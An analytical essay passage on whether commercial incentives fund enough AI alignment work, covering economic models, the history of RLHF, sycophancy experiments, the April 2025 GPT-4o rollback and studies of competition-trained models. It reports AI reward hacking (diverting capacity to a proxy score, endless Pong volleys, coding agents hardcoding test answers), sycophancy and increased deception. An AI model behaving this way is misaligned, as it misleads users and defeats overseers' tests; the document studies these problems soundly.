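Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less frequent as training data increase. Hidden failures also fit the model poorly. L is the client's loss from accidents, through a damaged reputation or regulatory penalties. If nobody notices a fault, L is zero for that fault, and no one in the model pays to remove it. Competition makes clients careful about bad legal advice, but it would not lead them to fix a chatbot that recommends worse hotels without anyone noticing.

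### An AI agent that works for its own score

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a model in which wages and prices discourage misbehaviour even if customers don't notice it. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and a task that nobody authorised. For example, an agent at a software firm might use some of its capacity to pass performance tests without writing the software the firm needs. This is reward hacking with an explicit tradeoff, because capacity used on the tests is unavailable for the software.

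An agent with total capacity A diverts an amount b and leaves A − b for useful work. It chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit, and m is the fraction of it that people can expect to keep, since an economy-wide disaster may destroy part of it. f is the agent's *proxy score*, which rises by smaller and smaller amounts as the agent diverts more capacity. Pinter uses the formula f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight the objective gives to the proxy score and b₀ determines how quickly the gain from extra diversion shrinks.

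If the agent diverts anything, it stops where

m × Π′(A − b) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the gain in the proxy score from that unit. When the left side is larger at b = 0, the agent diverts nothing. An agent with the wrong objective can therefore still behave well, as long as useful work is rewarding enough.

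If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have fewer useful AI services for their employees to work with, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI service more profitable. This raises the left side of the condition, so the agents divert less than they would have if wages had stayed the same.

Shared risk has the opposite effect. The disaster becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. The disaster reduces profits but does not affect the proxy score, since a coding agent can earn credit for passing a test today even if the firm later loses its income. As the disaster becomes more likely, m falls, useful work looks less rewarding, and the agents divert even more capacity.

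When this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle into very different states. Pinter gives a numerical example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output. The example has three *equilibria*, states in which agents' expectations about total diversion turn out to be correct. Agents divert about 3% of their capacity in the first, 35% in the second and 87% in the third. By Pinter's formula, the chance of disaster is about 14% in the first and 99% in the third. The agents have the same objectives in all three, but different expectations. When they expect others to divert little, their profits look safe and they mostly do useful work. They divert more when they expect others to do so, because they then have little profit to protect. The middle equilibrium is unstable, because small errors in expectations grow and move the economy away from it.

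Owners in the basic model can't control what the agents do. Pinter later lets them buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for code that doesn't work. More verification lowers ψ and reduces diversion. If there were no shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, because when all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each firm earns less from verification than it expected. With shared risk, owners could buy too much or too little, since some of the protection from disaster goes to everyone else.

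A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification, starting from what owners would choose for themselves, does make people better off. Useful output stays about the same, while diversion and the risk of disaster both fall. The clearest market failure in the model is therefore the wrong balance between capacity and control. In the basic version, firms also install too much AI capacity because each ignores its own contribution to the shared risk. With two industries, however, Pinter finds a case where firms in one of them install too little.

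The verification result is the part of the model closest to the steering problem, but owners in the model buy more of an existing control method rather than invent a better one. A better method would make verification cheaper for every firm, including those that hadn't paid for the research, and the model leaves out this spillover. Even if we found that firms buy enough verification, we would therefore know little about whether they do enough research on how to verify.

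The model's numbers should also be treated with caution. To find plausible values, Pinter asked four language models about an imagined population of 10,000 software firms and collected three assessments from each. The central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of their capacity, with a yearly chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. All of them led to a single equilibrium, in which shared risk added little diversion. Some of the more pessimistic scenarios gave chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

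Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and notes that the low diversion figure is largely an input. It came from the language models, and the calculation then worked out how much shared risk would add. The twelve answers came from four models trained on much of the same text, so they are not independent measurements. Better estimates would need data on how much capacity agents actually divert and how this changes with rewards and prices.

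### Races between developers

Competition makes the client firms in Tsoy's model more careful, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that it could have the opposite effect on AI developers. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They accept that customers will pay for safety they can recognise, but doubt that customers, or even developers, can judge a complex AI model well.

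Askell and colleagues mainly argue that if the first developer to release a system gets the largest reward, the delay from testing costs a developer more than the testing itself. If one developer cuts its safety work to move ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Armstrong and co-authors with identifying this "race to the bottom" in AI development.

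Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Two developers compete for a prize of $100 million, and each has an even chance of winning if they both test thoroughly. A developer that skips testing beats one that doesn't, but if it wins, faults in its product cost it $30 million. Their expected profits, in millions, are:

| | The other tests | The other skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that tests | 50 | 0 |
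| A developer that skips testing | 70 | 35 |

Each developer expects to earn more by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip it and expect $35 million each. If they could trust each other to test, they would each expect $50 million. The public would also gain, though the table doesn't include that benefit.

Now suppose that courts, regulators or angry customers raise the cost of the faults to $60 million. A developer that skips testing while the other tests expects only $40 million, so it does better to test. But if it expects the other to skip, it does better to skip too, because it expects $20 million from skipping and nothing from testing. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both developers test and one where both skip, and which one occurs depends on what each believes the other will do. If the faults cost more than $100 million, skipping is never profitable.

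This fits Askell and colleagues' explanation of why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't generally race to the bottom. Regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains from cooperating, small losses from cooperating when others don't, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats.

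Askell and colleagues note that being first may not matter so much in AI. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some business scholars think latecomers often have the greater advantage. If second place were worth as much as first in the example, a developer that skipped testing would lose money. Askell and colleagues present their argument as covering more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. To approximate a worst case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, although the researchers don't believe this.

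*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the trade-off between speed and safety in developing AI. Pinter cites the paper but distinguishes such work, which examines people's decisions, from his own, which examines how AI agents use the capacity that people give them. Both problems could occur together, since developers might release agents early to win a race, and the agents might then divert capacity in ways that put everyone at risk.

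The race model and Tsoy's model make different predictions about competition because the companies in them compete over different things. Tsoy's clients compete on cost, and accidents immediately raise their costs. Developers in the race model compete on time, and safety work delays them. A real developer competes on both, since its customers may leave after a bad failure or switch to a rival that releases a better model first. Competition will make it more careful only if customers notice failures and punish them more heavily than delays.

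### Serving the operator and serving society

A developer could also do exactly what its customers pay for and still leave society worse off. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes alignment with an AI system's operator, the person or company the system works for, from alignment with society.

A landlord might use an AI agent to write letters that persuade tenants to drop valid legal claims. The agent is reliable, does what the landlord wants and hides nothing from him. Customers like him will pay for this even though it harms their tenants. Better steering makes this problem worse, because a less skillful agent would persuade fewer tenants.

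A finding that incentives are adequate may apply to only some steering research. The steering problem is largely about the operator, although Christiano's definition also counts side effects. Developers could capture a large share of the benefits of research that makes agents obedient, but close to none of the benefits of research that makes them considerate to strangers. A company might then spend nearly the ideal amount on the first kind and almost nothing on the second.

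Askell and colleagues make a similar point about tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Bias in such a tool harms the defendant more than the institution that bought it. They expect companies to invest too little in preventing such harm unless the law or public pressure holds them responsible for it.

### The assumptions that decide the results

Small differences between models can reverse their policy implications. Tsoy finds that a rule requiring a minimum level of safety never reduces total safety investment. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak rule can backfire. Both models have a single developer, but the earlier one has only one client, uses a different formula for the cost of safety, and treats competition and bargaining over fees differently. Nobody has yet shown which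 model is closer to the real market, so neither result alone is a safe guide to policy.

The 20√x example depends on the share of the value that the developer captures and on the shape of the curve, and nobody has measured either for alignment research. Economists could learn something about the share by tracking particular results after publication to see whether the developer that paid for them gained sales or every rival adopted them at no cost. The curve is harder to observe because it includes the value of research that nobody has done.

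Tsoy's optimistic result about clients depends on accidents costing them money. It should hold best for visible failures, where an angry customer or a regulator makes the client pay. The pessimistic result about the developer depends on how much of its clients' savings it can collect in fees. A developer with strong bargaining power would invest closer to the best level, although clients might have other reasons to dislike such a powerful supplier.

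In Pinter's model, prices can discipline an agent only because its objective includes the firm's profit. If its objective included only the proxy score, changes in wages would have no effect on it and it would divert everything it could. The feedback from shared risk depends on the proxy score surviving a disaster that destroys profits. If both fell in the same proportion, the feedback would disappear, along with the multiple equilibria it creates. Both conditions depend on what training puts into an AI system, which economists can't determine by studying markets.

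Races between developers depend on how much an early release is worth and how much of the cost of a fault the developer bears. A serious accident could raise the cost developers bear, which would make the race among those remaining less dangerous.

Apart from the first example, none of these calculations describes research whose results are uncertain. In Tsoy's model, a company buys more safety data and accidents decline along a known curve. In Pinter's, a firm buys more verification and the agent's temptation falls at a known rate. The steering problem is still open, so a developer might spend a great deal without finding a method that works beyond what people can check. It might also find one but be unable to convince buyers that it works. Both possibilities lower the developer's expected profit, and both are worst for hidden failures. These models also mostly leave out when the money arrives,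 so they can't show whether companies neglect research that would take ten years to pay off.

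## A test case: who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the clearest example of a steering method that became a commercial standard. If customer demand is enough to produce such methods, people seeking profit should have developed RLHF, or at least been close behind those who did. The original papers and later accounts by people involved describe its development in fair detail.

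### From video games to summaries

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and started working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected the method to have problems when people find it hard to evaluate what a model has done, and he already had ideas for fixing this. But few people would work on fixes for a method they thought nobody could use, so he set out to show that the simple version worked.

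Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed a person two video clips of the AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A *reward model* learned to predict the answers, and the AI then trained to get a high score from the reward model. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

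e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If R₁ is larger by 2, the chance is about 88%.

The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a good backflip. Five hours of feedback on an Atari game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing. The method also produced an early case of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley endlessly.

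Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, from 2012 and 2014, and used a formula that goes back to a 1952 statistics paper. Their main contribution was to make the approach efficient enough for large neural networks and much harder tasks.

Three of the six researchers worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, which belonged to Google. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced the method as a step towards safe AI, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) connected it with DeepMind's technical safety team. The researchers also had an ordinary scientific motive, which was to make reinforcement learning usable for tasks whose goals are hard to specify. OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, so its half of the project was closer to outside research than to product development,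 while DeepMind's half was safety-motivated work that a company paid for.

Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by the middle of 2018, but an early prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team that year. Irving also saw RLHF as a first step, in his case towards *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a difficult question. In 2019 the team finished its first language-model project, which trained models to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise. The team had to build much of the infrastructure itself, and Christiano says his original timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

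Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In 2020 it published a paper on summarising Reddit posts, in which the model wrote better summaries than the posters had. When the researchers pushed the model too hard towards high scores, its summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive, so they added a penalty for straying too far from human examples. Christiano thought the method now looked ready for use in a product.

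### InstructGPT

By then OpenAI had a product, the language model GPT-3, which it had started selling access to in 2020. But customers found the model hard to direct. In Kahn (2022), *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might respond with a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang, because it had learned to predict what text comes next on a web page.

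Some of Christiano's team began adapting RLHF for the product. Ryan Lowe eventually led this work, which moved to a separate team, and Leike took over from Christiano when he left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

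1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusted the model towards higher scores.

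The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

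The last training step for the largest model used 60 units of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out the contractors' wages and failed experiments, but RLHF was clearly a cheap way to improve the product. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

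OpenAI made InstructGPT its default in January 2022, more than four and a half years after the 2017 paper and after more than a year of testing with customers. Leike told Kahn that these customers much preferred it, but OpenAI published no sales figures to show what that preference was worth. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike wrote that the change was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

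Customers wanted InstructGPT once they could try it, but the way they had used GPT-3 gave little sign of this. They didn't often send it plain instructions, presumably because they had learned that it wouldn't follow them, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write the first instructions. A company that chose its research by watching how people used its product might have missed the demand, although applicants on OpenAI's waiting list had described what they hoped to do.

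OpenAI's alignment team ran the project. The team wanted methods that would also work on future systems, and saw RLHF as a building block for aligning superhuman ones. Ouyang and colleagues contrasted this goal with that of ordinary commercial training on human data, which is to perform well on one company's task. Their first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, and they worried that companies might not use a method with a high alignment tax, meaning a large loss of performance in exchange for alignment. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in.

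InstructGPT improved mostly on failures that people can easily see, such as ignoring an instruction. The contractors' ratings were a less reliable guide to other faults. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them compared each set of answers. The researchers had told them to reward humility, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Training on approval can also produce sycophancy, which users may like more than hedging.

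### What would have happened otherwise

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022. Two months later Christiano published his defence of the earlier research. He was replying to people in AI safety who thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development.

Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more valuable over time, but thought this made it increasingly certain that somebody else would have developed it. His team had done the work before it mattered much commercially, and he thought this early start was still useful because it let researchers move on to harder problems sooner.

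Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. He also doubted that others would soon have built RLHF anyway. By his account, a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up an RLHF pipeline. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

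His dates are wrong. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, about two and a half years before ChatGPT. The earlier release helps his argument in one way, since rivals had an extra year to build a pipeline. But OpenAI didn't announce that customers preferred a model trained with human feedback until January 2022, which left rivals ten months to respond before ChatGPT. The fact that they didn't respond in that time is weak evidence that they would have taken much longer.

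Habryka's claim about other laboratories also has an exception, so it is false as he stated it. In September 2022 DeepMind, which was certainly trying to build more capable AI, published work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from people's judgements. However, Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams that didn't descend from Christiano's work or share his ideas. Sparrow doesn't meet that test, because DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper and one of Sparrow's authors was Irving, who had started the language-model team at OpenAI. DeepMind also kept Sparrow as a research project and didn't sell it.

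Work that had little to do with OpenAI is better evidence that others would have developed the method. Ouyang and colleagues list papers from 2016 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward in tasks including translation, dialogue and story generation. None of these produced a general assistant, but they suggest that the basic idea didn't depend on one team.

Other researchers taught models to follow instructions without RLHF. In 2021 two groups published FLAN and T0, models trained on large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the same collections, their contractors preferred InstructGPT to either version nearly 80% of the time. Ouyang's group thought one reason was that the public tasks were mostly ones software can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers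 used OpenAI's models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Access to customers therefore gave OpenAI's researchers an advantage, whatever their motives.

How much RLHF was worth depends on what a company would have used instead. People preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version of GPT-3 that only imitated the contractors' written answers. That figure measures how often they preferred InstructGPT, not by how much. A slight but consistent improvement could win that often without being worth a higher price.

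Christiano and Habryka also discussed two of OpenAI's later models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and it trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. But other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models, and one user had found ChatGPT much better at conversation than text-davinci-002.

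Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence for his side. He thought that its alarming behaviour in early 2023 made it commercially unviable, and that Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF. The claim about training relied on another commenter's guess, and poor training data or the connection to a search engine could also explain the behaviour. A third commenter suggested that RLHF might help only modestly with giving good answers but more with avoiding terrible ones. If so, the usual quality comparisons would underestimate RLHF's commercial value, because a company may decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers.

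The two men came closer to agreeing on ChatGPT's overall effect on investment. Christiano accepted that it might have added $10 billion if investment was defined very broadly. Habryka put total investment for 2023 under that definition at $200 billion to $500 billion. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become.

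Christiano also expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too. Schulman co-authored both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the InstructGPT paper, so even if Christiano's most likely replacement had developed RLHF, the profit motive would not clearly have been the reason.

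In 2021, Cotra guessed that without Christiano, nobody would have published a paper comparable to the one on summarising for another year or so. That is compatible with much of what both men said. If the whole delay had carried through to the product, OpenAI would have made InstructGPT its default in January 2023 instead of January 2022. The delay could have been shorter, because a company that already sold GPT-3 had more reason to hurry than a non-profit in 2017. It could have been longer if the 2017 and 2019 papers had never appeared either, since Cotra was asking only about the later one.

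The implications for commercial incentives depend on whether Habryka or Christiano is right about the value of RLHF. If Habryka is right, a method worth billions of dollars was available in a public paper for five years, and hardly anyone without ties to the original team used it to build a general assistant. That would be a serious market failure. If Christiano is right, companies sensibly ignored RLHF because it wasn't yet worth much to them. Safety-motivated researchers were ahead of the market on both accounts, but on Christiano's, their lead was probably a year or two on something companies would have developed anyway.

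A lead like that is useful only if researchers use it. Christiano hoped to use it for techniques such as debate, which are meant for work that people can't easily check. He later said he had expected these to start working with much smaller models than they did, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument against the value of the early work, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

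### Two later methods

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is an example of a method that came from a university. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023. It uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers adjust the language model directly, so that preferred answers become more likely and rejected answers less likely than they were at the start. If training multiplies the probability of answer A by g_A and that of answer B by g_B, the model's implied chance that a person prefers A is

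g_A^β / (g_A^β + g_B^β),

where β controls how closely the model has to stay to its starting point. Suppose that β is 1, and that training raises A's probability from 2% to 3% and cuts B's from 4% to 3%. Then g_A is 1.5, g_B is 0.75, and the implied chance is two thirds. Training pushes these chances towards the choices that people actually made.

Companies adopted DPO quickly. The French developer Mistral AI used it for a model it released in December 2023, seven months after the DPO paper, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in April 2024. In May 2024, *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, listed two more methods, IPO and KTO, that also learn from human preferences without necessarily learning a reward function. DPO spread much faster than RLHF had, probably because developers already knew that training on preferences was valuable and DPO made it simpler.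 DPO's success shows that outsiders can improve what companies sell, but it doesn't show that companies had neglected the problem.

Methods that clearly began in product work are harder to find, partly because companies don't have to publish how they train their products. The closest example in this history is FeedME, the method OpenAI used for text-davinci-002. People rate the model's answers, and the model learns to imitate the highest-rated ones. In January 2022, OpenAI disclosed that the InstructGPT models it was selling used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in its paper, and said it would describe the method later. It was selling text-davinci-002 by spring 2022, and by the end of November it had released text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO.

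FeedME gives Christiano's argument some support. When OpenAI had a product to improve, it was willing to sell a model trained with a simpler method than the one its researchers had published. But a few months later, it evidently thought PPO was worth the extra effort. FeedME is also a poor example of what the profit motive produces by itself, because OpenAI already had the contractors, ratings and experience that its alignment team had built up.

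### How much weight the history can bear

Three methods are too few to estimate what share of steering research the market would produce. They are also unrepresentative, because people write histories of methods that succeeded. If researchers in 2018 had found a way to make models more honest about things users can't check, but no company had wanted to pay for it, the method would probably not be famous enough to include here.

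RLHF offers some evidence for both sides of the argument. Companies paid for most of the work, supplied the computing and the customers' prompts, and adopted the method when it improved their product, which supports the case for the market. The earlier academic papers and OpenAI's non-profit years support the case for outsiders. But the people who did most to develop RLHF were mainly employees who wanted to reduce long-run risk. Neither a company that cared only about profit nor a university without access to GPT-3 would have been in the same position.

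The history is therefore better evidence about safety-motivated staff than about outside research. It suggests that such staff can get a method developed sooner, perhaps by a year or more, when companies will later want it anyway. It is much weaker evidence about failures hidden from customers, because RLHF became a commercial standard by fixing ones they could see.

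## Experiments on what users and competition reward

Developers learn what customers want from ratings, trials of new versions and figures on who comes back. These record what people liked at the time. A user might rate an answer differently after thinking about it for a week or seeing what happened when they followed it. Researchers have found signs of this problem in chatbots that flatter people and in models trained to win simulated markets. Developers should have more incentive to fix coding agents that cheat, because the customer can end up with a program that doesn't work.

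### Flattery and its effects

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. *Science* published the results in March 2026, after a preprint in October 2025.

The researchers first gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 requests and statements, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. About 2,000 of the items came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers had lost the vote, but on average the models still sided with the writer in 51% of them. Another 6,560 items described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

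The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half the chatbots endorsed the person's actions, about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other half did not endorse them.

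After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. In an exploratory analysis of messages participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

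Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source 6% to 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Changing its tone from warm to neutral did not significantly change its influence on their judgement. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI didn't either, although they trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a person.

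A developer that trained on these ratings would make its chatbot more sycophantic. The ratings also leave out the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology and has no say in how the chatbot behaves.

However, the participants only said that they would return, and the researchers didn't check whether they did. Someone whose marriage got worse after months of such advice might think less of the chatbot. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral option, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism, and a candid chatbot with more tact might have done better.

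Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiments support the narrower claim that immediate feedback rewards sycophancy, but they don't show what companies do with that feedback. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one decision it made about how to use such feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days. The changes to the model's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

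Most of the evidence before release favoured the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions and usage of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It sided with the users over the doubtful experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

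The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, encouraging their anger and approving impulsive plans. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

User feedback favoured the update before release, but it also seems to have contributed to the decision to reverse it, since OpenAI lists it among the signals it was watching at the time. This may be because a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, while sycophancy is easier to recognise as a pattern over many answers. OpenAI first gave a similar explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

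The optimists can fairly claim this as a success, since the worst version lasted only a few days. But OpenAI went back to the previous GPT-4o, which was not necessarily free of sycophancy. For their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues chose quarrels in which GPT-4o had sided with a person Reddit readers thought was in the wrong. Public feedback may work well against a sudden excess of flattery but do little about an ordinary amount that people enjoy.

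OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. The first two changes allow staff to overrule what customers appear to want. A company might do this to protect its reputation, but it has to know what to test for.

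### Models trained to win customers and votes

Companies that buy AI can also train it for their own purposes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when these companies train it to beat competitors. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices alignment.

The experiments gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: selling products, writing campaign statements for political candidates, and posting about news stories. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a product listed on Amazon, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, using a different life story for each. One training method taught the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. The models had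 instructions to remain truthful.

After training on 1,024 products, candidates or articles, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won by trained version | Fault | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
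| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Both measures rose in both models, though it is debatable whether populism is a fault in the same sense as a false claim. The only exception to the general rise was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell.

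The paper's summary makes the tradeoff look worse than the detailed results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The summary's election figures also combine one model's gain with the other model's faults. The percentages are also relative to low starting rates, so Llama's 14% rise means about one more misleading pitch in every 300.

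The extra false claims were too few to explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Even if each one had turned a sure loss into a win, together they would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, the trained model won mainly by writing more appealing pitches, and the false claims were a by-product. A seller could probably filter them out and keep nearly all the extra sales. Disinformation could explain a larger share of the gain for Qwen's social media posts, where it rose by 3.1 points and wins rose by 7.5.

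In the one case that El and Zou checked, simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what persuades people. Real people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. When the researchers replaced the simulated audience's life stories with simple facts such as age, sex and income, training still made the models more persuasive, but its effect on the faults was less consistent. Populism and misleading sales claims still rose by nearly a fifth on average, while election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

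A more serious limitation is that the simulated customers never receive the product. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the listing didn't mention the material. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims in this way. Such punishment seems less likely for the social media posts. One of them gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source article said at least 78, and hardly any reader would check.

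The experiment nearly reverses Tsoy's model, in which client companies pay for safety because accidents cost them money. Here the seller loses nothing by making a false claim, so training does not discourage false claims. Developers can still limit what their clients do. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards rejected the election material but did not similarly restrict the sales or social media material.

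### Cheating in coding tools

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the non-profit research institute MIRI, reports that coding agents often write a test's expected answers directly into the program, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat. Many customers for coding agents are programmers who will soon discover that the code is useless, so if commercial feedback corrects any kind of reward hacking, it should correct this one.

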